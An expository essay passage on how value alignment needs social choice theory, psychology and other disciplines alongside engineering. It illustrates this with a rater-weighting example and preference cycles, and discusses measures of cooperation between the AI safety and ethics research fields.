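Machine learning alone cannot settle whose judgements a model should learn from. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a doctor should tell a woman she is dying when her family wants to keep it from her. The chatbot could answer that the doctor should tell her (answer A) or that the doctor should respect the family's wishes (answer B). A company asks 70 people in one country and 30 in another which answer is better.

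| | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| First country (70 people) | 49 | 21 |
| Second country (30 people) | 3 | 27 |
| Every person counts equally | 52% | 48% |
| Each country counts equally | 40% | 60% |

An engineer can train the model to give either answer and can measure how accurately it predicts people's choices in each country. More data will improve those predictions but can't settle whether people or countries should count equally. If nobody considers that question, the model's answer will depend on where the company happened to hire more people.

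A third answer can make matters worse. Suppose answer C is that the doctor should first ask the woman how much she wants to know, and three groups of equal size rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two-thirds of the people then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so whichever answer the model gives, a majority would have preferred another. Economists and political scientists have long studied such cycles.

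*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, quotes a list of what each discipline could contribute to such problems, including political science and economics on social choice, psychology on human thinking and anthropology on culture. A psychologist could test whether people answer differently when they imagine being the patient. An anthropologist could find out whether families in the second country have other ways of letting a patient know. Neither would prove that one weighting is correct, and a philosopher probably couldn't either, but together they could help the company make the choice deliberately and defend it. Partial integration would be harmful here because the engineers could train an excellent model of the ratings without noticing that they had made a political choice.

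### The case for a loose federation

The disciplines do not have to merge. Gentner defended pluralism in cognitive science, and a similar arrangement could suit alignment. Political theorists would compare ways of weighting people's judgements, psychologists would study the people who make them, and engineers would train the models. This would be quicker than building a common theory, and an error in one discipline's theory need not spread to the others. Bo and colleagues want researchers to understand the methods of neighbouring fields, but do not think every safety researcher should run studies of people.

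A federation of fields works only if the fields use one another's results. According to the review of value alignment, the main barrier to cooperation is translating ideas between domains. For example, an engineer can't use a proof about voting until someone turns it into a procedure for combining ratings.

Whether one discipline's results change another's work is therefore a better sign of health than the number of disciplines at a conference. If a finding about biased raters leads a company to change how it collects ratings, the psychologists and engineers have specialised usefully. Much of the finding's value is lost if engineers only cite it in an introduction. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, offers a way to track this in the literature on safety and ethics. They find that papers mentioning the other field usually do so in passing, to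 support their own argument. Some papers discuss both fields' concerns but keep them separate, while "critical bridging" papers argue that safety has to include social harms and a variety of values. A growing share of bridging papers would be encouraging, especially if their proposals changed how engineers train or test models.

Simply counting studies of people would be misleading. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add participants to make a paper look well grounded without designing a study that answers its question. Better evidence would be how often benchmark designers check their benchmarks against people's experience, and whether psychologists can get alignment jobs that reward good psychology.

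Another sign is whether cooperation continues after a few people leave. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors from their network, the share of collaborations that stayed within safety or within ethics rose from 83 to 90 per cent. If new researchers formed enough links between the two sides, removing the best-connected authors would change that share less.
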